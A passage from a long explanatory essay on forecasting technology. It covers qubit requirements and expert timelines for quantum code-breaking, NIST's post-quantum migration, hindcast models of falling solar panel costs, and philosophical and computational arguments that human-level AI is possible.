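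Better qubits would help much more than additional ones. If engineers halved the physical error rate, the error rate at distance 27 would fall by a factor of 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, and 1,457 qubits would be enough for the stricter target. Forecasting a date therefore requires predicting the quality of future qubits as well as their number, and a modest mistake about quality changes the required number by a factor of several.

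### What the sceptics dispute

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, disputes the assumption about noise. He has argued that errors in real quantum systems will be correlated in ways that error correction cannot overcome, and that small devices will never become accurate enough for error correction to remove more errors than it adds. Willow is strong evidence against his second claim, because its error rate fell as the code grew.

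The evidence on correlated noise is more mixed. Google also tested repetition codes, which guard against only one type of quantum error at a time and can therefore reach distance 29 on a 72-qubit chip. Errors fell exponentially up to distance 15, then more slowly, and appeared to level off at about one in ten billion cycles. Bursts of errors caused this limit, hitting neighbourhoods of roughly 30 qubits at once, about once an hour. Google did not know what produced them. Kalai warns about this kind of noise, and it would be a problem for a machine that has to run for days. On earlier chips, though, a different type of burst had struck every ten seconds and stopped the improvement at one error in a million. Google attributes the disappearance of those earlier bursts to a redesigned component. For Kalai to be right, some correlated noise would have to survive every such redesign, and no experiment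 has shown that.

The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov, of the University of Montpellier, doubts that anyone can control such a machine precisely enough. Describing the state of a thousand qubits takes about 10³⁰⁰ continuous quantities, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. He also objects that real hardware can satisfy the theorem's assumptions only approximately. The usual reply is that nobody has to set those quantities one by one. Engineers control one or two qubits at a time, and the repeated checks turn a small drift into either no error or a definite error that the code can repair. Google tested something close to this by deliberately adding small rotation errors to the qubits. The larger codes still did better than the smaller ones as long as the total error stayed below a certain level.

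Dyakonov's doubt about scale is still unresolved. Willow stored one logical qubit and did not calculate with it. The best machines of 2026 have roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about a hundred logical ones, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), an assessment of the threat to cryptocurrencies. The case that physics allows a code-breaking machine is now about as strong as it can be without one, since a theorem shows that such a machine is possible if certain conditions hold, and an experiment has tested the main condition on a small scale. The case that people can build one at an acceptable cost is weaker. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if Λ fell towards 1 as codes grew, for a reason that no redesign could remove.

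### How many qubits a code-breaker needs

In 2019 Gidney and Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a run time of less than a week. Both estimates are for the same assumed hardware: a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours, an error rate of 0.1 per cent and a cycle of one microsecond.

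The twentyfold reduction therefore came entirely from better methods. The largest conceptual change was in the arithmetic. According to Gidney, many people had assumed that factoring an n-bit number takes at least n logical qubits, because the machine would have to hold numbers of that length. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher showed how to compute an approximate answer from much smaller pieces, which reduced the requirement to slightly more than half of n. Their method needed about 2 trillion of the resource-intensive operations, and Gidney reduced that number by a factor of more than a hundred. He also packed idle qubits more densely and used a method that takes fewer resources to prepare the special states that some operations consume.

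In 2026 several groups published even lower figures, mostly by assuming different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses atoms as qubits, which a machine can move so that distant ones can interact. The Pinnacle design, from the company Iceberg Quantum, uses superconducting qubits with many more connections each. The most recent estimate, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026), uses qubits designed to suppress one of the two main types of error on their own.

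| Estimate for 2,048-bit RSA | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, neighbours only |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Ten connections per qubit, some of them long |
| Movable atoms, March 2026 | About 67,000 to 102,000 | Longer with fewer qubits | Atoms that can change neighbours |
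| Cat qubits, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Qubits with built-in protection |

A lower qubit estimate does not necessarily mean that encryption will be broken sooner. Only the 2019 and 2025 figures measure progress on a fixed problem. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that machines with Pinnacle's connections may be harder to make accurately than larger, simpler ones, and that nobody has yet simulated its codes extensively or found efficient decoders for them. A 2021 paper in *Physical Review Letters* had already reached 13,436 qubits by assuming a special quantum memory and a run of 177 days.

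Elliptic-curve cryptography looks more exposed. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* reports that one team estimated fewer than half a million superconducting qubits could break its 256-bit version within minutes. The team withheld its circuits, presumably to avoid helping attackers, and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning the details. In June 2026 an independent group openly published a construction that needs comparable resources for the main step. Half a million qubits is still more than 400 times as many as the best machines have.

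As with the uranium needed for a bomb, a revised estimate of the qubits needed to break encryption changes the likely date but not whether it can be done. A date worked out in 2019 from the growth of hardware towards 20 million qubits would have relied on a requirement that mathematicians later changed. No forecast could have included Chevignard and colleagues' method before they found it.

### Surveys of the date

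The longest-running survey on the subject comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body, and the security company evolutionQ. In an early edition, experts generally acknowledged that they did not know when a code-breaking machine would arrive. The 26 experts surveyed for the institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published in March 2026, gave on average a 28 to 49 per cent chance of one within ten years and 51 to 70 per cent within fifteen. Each range runs from a pessimistic to an optimistic reading of the same answers. The ten-year figure is the highest in the survey's seven editions, according to *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*.

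Project Eleven (2026), a company that works on quantum threats to cryptocurrencies, published a bolder forecast. Its model gives 2033 as the central date for a quantum computer that could break encryption, with an optimistic date of 2030 and a pessimistic date of 2042.

These numbers deserve less trust than the measurement of Λ. The panel is small, and Michele Mosca, who co-wrote the survey, runs evolutionQ, which has a commercial interest in the threat. Project Eleven has a similar interest. That does not make the survey's answers wrong, but neither forecast has a track record to check. The survey began in 2019, so none of its ten-year forecasts has come due. The experts also answered before the October estimate for cat qubits, and probably before most of the other estimates of 2026.

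The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* also states that there is "no known fundamental barrier" to the machine, which makes it a matter of "when" rather than "if". This is a forecast that the machine will eventually be built, and it does not follow from the theorem or from the lack of a known barrier.

### Acting without a date

Organizations can decide to replace their encryption without a good forecast. Mosca proposed a simple test. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years it will take to move to new encryption, and Z the number of years until a code-breaking machine exists. If X + Y is greater than Z, some of the data is at risk, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once the machine is available. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The test does not require an exact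 value for Z, as the technology site Whizcore points out.

Suppose a hospital must keep medical records confidential for 25 years and needs ten years to replace its encryption, starting in 2027. The last records it sends under the old system, in 2037, must stay secret until 2062. X + Y is 35 years, so the hospital is safe only if no code-breaking machine exists before then. Experts who expect the machine in 2033 therefore give the hospital the same advice as those who expect it in 2042. For a shop that must keep its orders secret for one year and can switch in three, X + Y is only four years, and the difference between the forecasts may matter.

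The test still requires some judgment about dates. Someone who was confident that Z is above 35 could tell the hospital to wait. But the hospital needs to judge only that the machine might well arrive within 35 years, and the evidence supports that judgment much better than it supports any particular year. The test does not determine how much the hospital should spend. If the machine arrives in 15 years, even an instant switch would protect only the records that attackers have not already copied.

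The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the federal government, began its search for replacements in 2016, three years before the 20-million-qubit estimate. It evaluated cryptographers' proposals over several rounds and issued the first three standards in August 2024. The methods they specify, called "post-quantum", run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve.

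*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published in final form on 27 October 2026, sets out NIST's timetable. NIST will deprecate RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography and related methods after 2030, meaning that users may keep using them but must accept the risk. After 2035 it will disallow them for protecting data under its standards. An executive order of June 2026 sets earlier deadlines for the most sensitive federal systems, which must adopt new methods for exchanging secret keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. Replacing key exchange first makes sense under Mosca's test, because attackers can store encrypted secrets now and read them later, but they cannot use a future machine to forge a signature today.

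These deadlines depend heavily on Y, and none of them is a prediction that the machine will arrive in that year. Changing cryptography is slow because software, hardware and certificates all have to change. Past changes took 10 to 20 years, as NIST notes in MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Officials can estimate Y from that experience, but nobody has a comparable record for Z. People still disagree about how much time is left. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, said in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* that 2031 was "way too late", and Google has set itself a 2029 target.

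NIST is already revising the timetable. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum method, discovered by one of its AI models, for solving certain problems related to the mathematics behind two of the new standards. A panel of 21 cryptographers found that, at the sizes in use, the method would take more computing power than known attacks that were already impractical. NIST (2026) said three days later that it remained confident in its standards, but it urged organisations to move to them faster. It also plans to retire the old methods sooner, though it has not given new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

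Nobody has proved that the new standards are safe. Cryptographers trust them because years of attempts to break them have failed, which is weaker evidence than Shor's theorem about RSA. NIST therefore lets organisations combine an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both.

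## The falling cost of solar panels

Unlike code-breaking quantum computers, solar panels have a forecast record that anyone can check. By 1958, when they powered the satellite Vanguard I, they were clearly possible, and the open question was how cheap they would become. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that a watt of solar capacity (enough panel to generate one watt in full sunlight) cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. A method that could have predicted such a fall would count against Landau-Taylor's claim that nobody can predict the timing of technology.

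### Two laws of falling cost

Gordon Moore, later the head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Economists now use "Moore's law" more generally for any technology whose cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

*p*ₜ = *p*₀ *e*^(μ*t*)

Here *p*₀ is the starting cost, *t* is the number of years and μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost. For solar panels since 1980, μ is about −0.10, which means the cost has fallen by just under 10 per cent a year. The drift is −0.50 for transistors and −0.02 for American milk.

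Under Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 paper on the cost of aircraft, cost depends on cumulative production instead of time, and falls by the same percentage each time that production doubles. Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* gives a price of $106.09 a watt in 1976, when the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, and $0.38 in 2019, when it had installed 578,553 megawatts. That is almost 21 doublings, with an average price fall of about 24 per cent each time. Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20% every time global capacity doubled* gives a lower figure. The two can differ because a line through two end points need not match the trend through all the years between them.

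Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially. Solar output grew by 44 per cent a year for three decades, according to Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. At that rate output doubles every 1.9 years, so a 20 per cent fall in cost per doubling means a fall of about 11 per cent a year, close to what Moore's law gives. Once growth slows, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly, while Moore's law predicts the same yearly fall as before. In tests on past data, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than Moore's law.

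The choice between the two laws matters more for policy. Under Moore's law, a government that wants cheap panels can wait, but under Wright's law it can make costs fall faster by buying panels. Way and colleagues prefer Wright's law for this reason. They don't claim that experience itself lowers costs, only that it accompanies things that do, such as research and effort, and is easier to measure.

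### Forecasting from the past

To find out how often trends like the fall in solar panel costs continue, Farmer and Lafond used a method called hindcasting. They made forecasts as if from past years, using only the data available by then, and compared them with what followed.

They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by the drift plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a shortage of silicon makes panels dearer this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price and does not assume a return to the old trend line. To make a forecast, they averaged the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extended the latest price at that rate for τ years. They divided each error by *K*, the typical size of that technology's yearly shocks, so that they could pool the errors for solar panels with those for beer or polyester. If the shocks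 are independent, the expected squared error in these units is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ in the second bracket comes from the accumulating shocks. The τ²/*m* comes from misjudging the drift, which adds more error with each year of the forecast but less as the forecaster uses more data. The fraction in front allows for the error in estimating *K*. With only five past changes, the expected squared error is 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead and 60 for ten years ahead, so the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one. With 33 past changes, it is only about 3.6 times as large.

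Farmer and Lafond applied this to 53 technologies and made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, each based on five past changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that shocks persist, so a bad year tends to be followed by another. They therefore added a parameter for this persistence, θ, and chose the value that best matched the errors (0.63). This means the overall size of the errors is partly fitted to the data. But the same value also matched the errors at twenty different horizons and the shape of their distribution, which fitting a single parameter did not guarantee.

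The choice of technologies is a more serious weakness. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known which technologies to leave out. Most of the remaining 53 are chemicals and metals. The researchers used whatever cost series they could find, so products that never reached the market could not appear. Their results show that forecasters can put reliable error bars on cost forecasts for technologies that are already improving, but not that they can identify those technologies in advance.

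### A ten-year band for solar panels

For solar panels Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10, a *K* of 0.15 and a 2013 price of $0.82. With persistence included, the variance of the forecast is *K*² × *A*\*/(1 + θ²), where

*A*\* = −2θ + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)θ/*m* + θ²)(τ + τ²/*m*)

A forecast for 2023, ten years ahead, then works out as follows:

- The central forecast is 0.82 × *e*^(−1), or $0.30 a watt in 2013 money.
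- The term τ + τ²/*m* is 10 + 100/33, or 13.0. Persistence raises this to 23.5.
- The standard deviation of the log price is 0.15 × √23.5, or 0.73.
- Two standard deviations either way multiply or divide the price by about 4.3, so the 95 per cent band runs from $0.07 to $1.29.

The top of the band is above the starting price. On these figures, there was about an 8 per cent chance that panels would cost more in 2023 than in 2013, even after decades of decline. For 2030 the chance falls to about 5 per cent, the figure Farmer and Lafond give, because the downward drift has more years to accumulate.

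The model can also be used to estimate when panels would cost a third of what they did in 2013. The central estimate is 2024, eleven years later, but the model gives about a one-in-six chance that they would be that cheap in 2019, rising to five in six in about 2037. The date is therefore uncertain by well over a decade, even though the trend is unusually regular and the target is precisely defined.

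### What prices did next

Prices for Chinese modules (finished panels) fell from $2 a watt in 2010 to 9 cents in December 2025, according to Semafor's *Chinese solar panel prices rise in sign of price war easing* (2026). Adjusted for inflation, 9 cents is roughly 6.5 cents in 2013 money. The same model, run twelve years ahead, gives a central forecast of 25 cents and a band from about 5 cents to $1.27. The actual price was near the bottom of this band, and the model gave only about a one-in-twenty chance of a price that low or lower. The comparison is rough because Chinese prices are lower than those in many other markets.

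Some of that fall was not due to technological progress. CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* reports that factories could make more than twice as many modules in 2024 as the world installed, and that prices halved in 2023 and fell by another quarter in 2024. *The factors shaping Chinese module prices* (Shaw, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that the lows of 7 to 9 cents were below the cost of production. Prices then recovered to 11.4 cents by mid-April 2026, partly because silver had become more expensive, according to the Financial Times' *Solar panel prices rise after China clampdown on producer competition*. SMM's *H1 2026 Overseas PV Market Review* gives an export price of around 11 cents at the end of June.

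One price falling inside such a wide band is weak support for the method, since many other prices would have fallen there too. The thousands of hindcasts are much better evidence, and so is the comparison with what other forecasters were predicting at the time.

Way and colleagues compared the actual fall in the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020 with 2,905 projections from nine teams whose models inform international climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and none of the projections reached 6 per cent. The actual fall was 15 per cent a year. At the average projected rate, the cost would have dropped by about a quarter over the decade, but it dropped by about 80 per cent. The modellers did not intend their projections as forecasts, but governments used them to judge what a change of energy system would cost. Many of the models also assumed a "floor" below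 which the cost of solar power could never fall, and actual costs repeatedly dropped below it.

Way and colleagues cite a 2010 forecast of solar costs in 2020 that used a simple form of Wright's law and was far more accurate than any of the modellers' projections from that time. It is only one forecast, and people already knew that solar technology was improving quickly. But its author made it without hindsight, using a method that others could have inspected, so it contradicts the broad reading of Landau-Taylor's claim.

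Their own forecasts add error bars to Wright's law and estimate what solar electricity will probably cost if the world installs a given amount of capacity. The forecasts don't predict how much the world will install, which depends on governments and investors. When the researchers tested the method on past data, most later costs of solar power, wind power and batteries fell within the 95 per cent bands. The method did worse for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water and had a short, erratic price record.

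If the world replaces fossil fuels quickly, their range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026) puts the actual cost at $44, the same as in 2024. The cost rose by 0.6 per cent in 2024, partly because of financing, even though the cost of building renewable plants mostly fell by more than a tenth, according to the agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025). Cheaper modules now lower the total cost less because modules make up only about 30 per cent of the cost of a solar system, as TaiyangNews' *Global Solar Market Faces Pressure; Long-Term Growth Intact* reports.

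The forecasting method allows for bad years, so two years of flat costs do not refute it. Solar costs also rose for a time in the mid-2000s. But IRENA's *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025* projects that costs will fall far more slowly until 2035 than they have so far. If installations keep growing fast and costs barely change for a decade, Way and colleagues' forecast will look wrong.

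### What made the forecasts testable

Solar forecasters agree on what they are predicting. A dollar per watt meant nearly the same thing in 1980 as in 2013. Television sets, which are also in Farmer and Lafond's data, improved so much that their price alone understates the progress. Solar forecasters also had decades of prices, from which they could estimate both the trend and its usual disturbances. One price series contains few independent ten-year periods, so solar data alone could never have shown whether the ten-year error bars were right, but forecasters could also use data from dozens of other technologies. The dates being forecast had already passed, so the testers could compare the forecasts with actual prices.

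A first-time invention lacks most of this. In 1933 Szilard had no yearly series that measured the distance to a chain reaction, and reactors had no price before one existed. The solar series also begin after the invention, so they could not have helped anyone in 1900 predict when the first practical solar cell would appear. AI forecasters do have a measured series in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, but to get a date for human-level AI from it, they must also decide what length counts as human level.

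Where no data series exists, forecasters have to rely on judgment, which can err in the same direction for a long time. Farmer and Lafond note that American forecasts of nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

### The record for new inventions

Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, observes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that most arguments about whether people can forecast technology decades ahead are lists of anecdotes. Optimists list forecasts that look prescient, and pessimists list failures. Muehlhauser looked for studies that had checked whole collections of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, but he found only a few, and they disagree.

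In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list. The panel found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) checked forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated their accuracy as high. But Fye and colleagues (2013) concluded that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses.

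These hit rates are a poor measure of how well people forecast, because they depend on how hard the questions are. Predicting that a weapon already under development will be in service in 25 years is much easier than predicting a new kind of weapon, and a forecaster can raise her score by choosing easy questions. The usual remedy is to compare her score with random guessing, which works when a question has a fixed list of answers, such as whether a party will win or lose an election. But there is no obvious way to guess at random about a forecast like "scientists will have invented this by 2000", and Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random baseline that Fye and colleagues used. Most of the old forecasts he saw also lacked probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was overconfident.

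Muehlhauser commissioned a further study from Mullins (2018), a researcher who had worked on the earlier data. Mullins publicly registered the plan in advance and published every forecast with the evidence used to judge it. Muehlhauser still found the results hard to learn from, and the forecasts he quotes help to explain why. Some are easy to check, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 and a 1980 forecast that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. Others are too vague to judge, such as a 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Most of the checkable forecasts he quotes concern quantities that people were already measuring, while the vague ones mostly concern things that did not yet exist.

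No one has properly measured how well people predict inventions, so the evidence does not show that they are bad at it. One reader in an online discussion titled *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* was puzzled that people keep treating the question as one with a yes-or-no answer. Forecasting the price of an established, improving technology is feasible, with qualifications, but nobody has the data to say whether the arrival of a new one can be forecast.

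### Popper, Deutsch and discoveries nobody has made

Some philosophers think that better data could never fill this gap. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, because a full description of a future discovery would already be the discovery. He also argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and concluded that scientific methods cannot predict the course of history either.

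The physicist David Deutsch draws a related distinction in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He uses "prediction" for a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, as the date of an eclipse follows from the theory of gravity, and "prophecy" for a claim to know what nobody can know yet. On this view, a forecast that depends on knowledge people have not yet created is a prophecy, even if the forecaster uses equations.

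Popper's argument is sound for the content of discoveries. Nobody in 1980 could have listed the improvements in cells and factories that would make panels cheap, but a forecaster did not need to know them to predict the price. As Way and colleagues put it, unit costs can be predictable even when the innovations behind them are not. Similarly, a patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what inventions they will cover.

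A follower of Deutsch could object that no good explanation supports such forecasts. Way and colleagues concede that nobody can yet forecast costs from first principles, so their method relies on past patterns, and testing it on past data cannot rule out that a pattern will break. These limits are real, and by Deutsch's standard the forecasts are probably not predictions. But people have checked the forecasts' error bars against thousands of past cases. Calling them prophecies puts them in the same class as guesses, and a government choosing between power stations would be foolish to treat them that way.

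Forecasting a single discovery is different again. Before Chevignard and colleagues found their method of saving qubits, someone could have forecast a 50 per cent chance of a saving that large within ten years. Popper's argument allows such a forecast, because it gives no hint of how the method works. But to know whether to trust the 50 per cent, other people would first have to agree on which past discoveries were similar, and then see how often those had arrived on time.

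## The argument from brains and computation that human-level AI is possible

Solar forecasters began with a panel that already worked. People who forecast human-level AI have no earlier version of the machine to start from, but they do have a working example of the intelligence it is supposed to match: the human brain. Many scientists and philosophers argue from that example, together with the theory of computation, that human-level AI must be possible. Their argument runs as follows:

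1. The human brain is a physical system, and its behaviour follows from physical laws.
2. Human brains perform cognitive tasks at human level.
3. A computer can calculate the physical processes that matter in a brain closely enough to reproduce that performance.
4. Therefore some program, running on some computer, would perform cognitive tasks as well as people do.

This conclusion does not establish when human-level AI might arrive, how large or expensive the computer would need to be, or whether anyone could find the program.

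The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defends a bolder version, which he calls the emulation argument. Its premises are that the brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be AI. By emulation he means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He concludes that there *will* be human-level AI unless something prevents people from using their abilities, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He is therefore forecasting that it will eventually arrive, though cautiously, since by "before long" he means within centuries.

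Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek gave a much shorter version of the argument in *Stephen Hawking*, a 2014 article in The Independent. They wrote that there is "no physical law precluding particles from being organised" in ways that compute better than human brains do. By itself, this could mean only that physicists know of no such law. The stronger claim that such a machine is physically possible also needs the premises about brains and computers.

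### The brain as a physical system

Every organ appears to consist of parts that interact according to laws, and Chalmers sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. Damage to particular brain regions removes particular abilities, and anaesthetics stop thought by acting on cells. Nobody has found neurons that violate ordinary physics and chemistry.

Finding a non-physical influence on the brain would refute this premise. Alan Turing, the mathematician who founded the theory of computation, supported the premise but believed there was evidence against it. Turing (1950) wrote that the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and that anyone who accepted it would soon have to give up the idea that bodies move simply according to the known laws of physics or similar ones. He called the resulting objection to thinking machines "quite a strong one". The telepathy experiments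 of his day have not held up, so the premise has survived this test.

The remaining alternative is a strong form of dualism, in which a non-physical mind acts on the brain. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some weaker forms of dualism about consciousness, finds little evidence for this one. He adds that the matter is not entirely settled, and that human-level AI may be impossible if such a mind exists and nobody can reproduce what it does.

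The premise that brains perform at human level is true almost by definition, but brains don't reach that level on their own. A person who can practise law has had a body, a language and about twenty years of education, so a perfect simulation of a newborn's brain would not be able to practise law. Turing expected this, and suggested building a "child machine" and teaching it. He thought it would not need legs or even eyes, and cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education requires only some means of two-way communication.

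### Whether a computer could follow the physics

The premise about computation needs the most support. Turing began with machines that jump between distinct states, like a light switch that is either on or off. Anyone with a complete table of such a machine's states and the jumps between them can predict what it will do. A digital computer can follow the table, so with enough storage and speed it can mimic any machine of this kind. This is why Turing called digital computers universal.

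A brain is not such a machine. As Turing acknowledged, a small error about the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next. He answered that the computer does not need to predict a particular brain's next move. His example was a differential analyser, which calculates with continuous quantities and makes small errors. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for π, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an observer would struggle to tell the two apart. Similarly, a simulated chess master only has to play as well as a particular master, without necessarily choosing the same moves.

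In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could actually exist. Michael Nielsen, writing in Quanta Magazine (2015), gives supernovae, the formation of black holes and the Big Bang as examples of what such a computer could simulate. The principle fails in this strict form under classical physics, because classical quantities vary continuously and a computer's input is finite. Deutsch described a quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knew, it could simulate every real finite system.

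He compared the principle to the conservation of energy rather than presenting it as a theorem of logic. No single observation can contradict the conservation of energy, but physicists would abandon it if a well-tested theory violated it. Nobody has derived the principle from the laws of physics, partly because physicists do not yet have a theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity. Read literally, the basic postulates of quantum mechanics permit processes that no computer could simulate, though nobody has found one in nature.

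These gaps would matter here only if human thought depended on such a process. The mathematician Roger Penrose believes that it does. He and the philosopher J. R. Lucas argue from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that mathematicians can see that certain rules are consistent, even though no machine following those rules can prove it. Turing had already replied that nobody has proved human minds are free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers too. Deutsch says that he and most other researchers in quantum computation find it implausible that the brain's abilities come from exotic physics. Chalmers points out that even if Penrose is right, people might build a device that uses the same process. The conclusion about computer programs would then be false, but human-level AI of another kind would still be possible.

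The argument depends on an empirical claim about physics that has not been refuted so far. Finding a process in neurons that affects thinking and that no computer can approximate would refute it. By the standard we apply to the claim that carbon dioxide causes warming, the conclusion that human-level AI is possible in principle is close to factual. Its practical importance depends on what kind of computer human-level AI would require.

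### A lookup table larger than the universe

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shows how easily a claim that something is possible in principle can be true. He considers the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a program and tries to tell which it is. People judge each other to be conscious within seconds or minutes, so he assumes that no judge would need more than 10²⁰ bits of conversation. A table could in principle list every possible conversation up to that length and, next to each, what a certain person would say next. A program that only looked up its replies in this table would pass the test.

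The table is finite, so a computer could in theory use it, but nobody could ever store it. Even for conversations of 40 characters, at eight bits per character, the table would need 2³²⁰ entries, or about 10⁹⁶, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Aaronson uses the lookup table to argue against Penrose. The claim that no program could pass the Turing test is false, because the table would pass it. An opponent of AI has to make a different claim, for instance that any program that passed would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that the table is close to the best possible program. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this, but he doesn't expect a proof either way soon, since mathematicians cannot yet prove much simpler claims about which problems are hard for computers.

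The table also weakens the case for AI. If "some program on some computer" can be any size, its existence does not show whether engineers could ever run it. Deutsch's version has the same limitation. In an essay posted by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he writes that a computer could emulate whatever physical objects do "provided it is given enough time and memory".

The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections between them, fits inside a skull and runs on roughly 20 watts. Human-level performance therefore does not require a physical system of astronomical size. It remains uncertain how much computation a digital computer would need to match the brain, and estimates vary enormously with how much detail of each neuron the computer must simulate. The amount would be impractical only if brains relied on a process that ordinary computers can simulate only with exponentially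 growing computation, such as a large quantum computation. In that case, people might be able to use a quantum computer instead.

### Whether anyone could find the program

An efficient program for simulating the brain might exist but be impossible to find, an idea Aaronson credits to the mathematician Gil Kalai. If finding the program takes exponential resources, people might never be able to write it, even though a computer could run it efficiently.

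Evolution seems to support the possibility of human-level AI, because it produced the brain without foresight. Chalmers argues that if an unintelligent process produced human-level intelligence, then people, who can plan, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with birds, bats and insects, which showed that flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane.

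Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a flaw in this reasoning. They describe one possible world where a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In another, intelligence takes so much luck to evolve that it does so on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In either world, people who ask how hard intelligence is to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet, since otherwise they would not be there to ask. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. The mere fact that humans evolved may therefore be no evidence of how hard it was.

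Philosophers disagree about how much our own existence reveals about how easily intelligence evolves. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should treat their own existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist. There would be far more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so this assumption strongly favours that possibility. Some philosophers object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the rival Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly picked from the observers who actually exist, so they have to look for clues in the details of evolutionary history.

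Timing is one such clue. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates it with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The easiest takes a hundredth of an hour on average and the hardest a hundred hours. Nearly every attempt fails, but in the rare successful runs all the hard locks seem to take similar times, usually a fraction of an hour, and so would a lock that takes a million years on average. A successful run's times are therefore weak evidence of how hard each hard lock was, but they give some evidence of how many there were, because a run with many hard locks tends to finish close to the end of the hour.

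Earth's habitable period corresponds to the hour. Suppose that intelligence required *n* hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the planet remains habitable. Among the planets that complete all of them within a habitable period *T*, the share that finish by time *t* is

(*t* / *T*)ⁿ

Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years, and Shulman and Bostrom use an estimate that Earth will stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so *t*/*T* is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, roughly 21 per cent of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. With twenty steps, about 1 per cent would have, and with a hundred, fewer than one in a billion. Earth's early finish is good evidence against a long series of hard steps, but it cannot rule out one or two steps of almost any difficulty.

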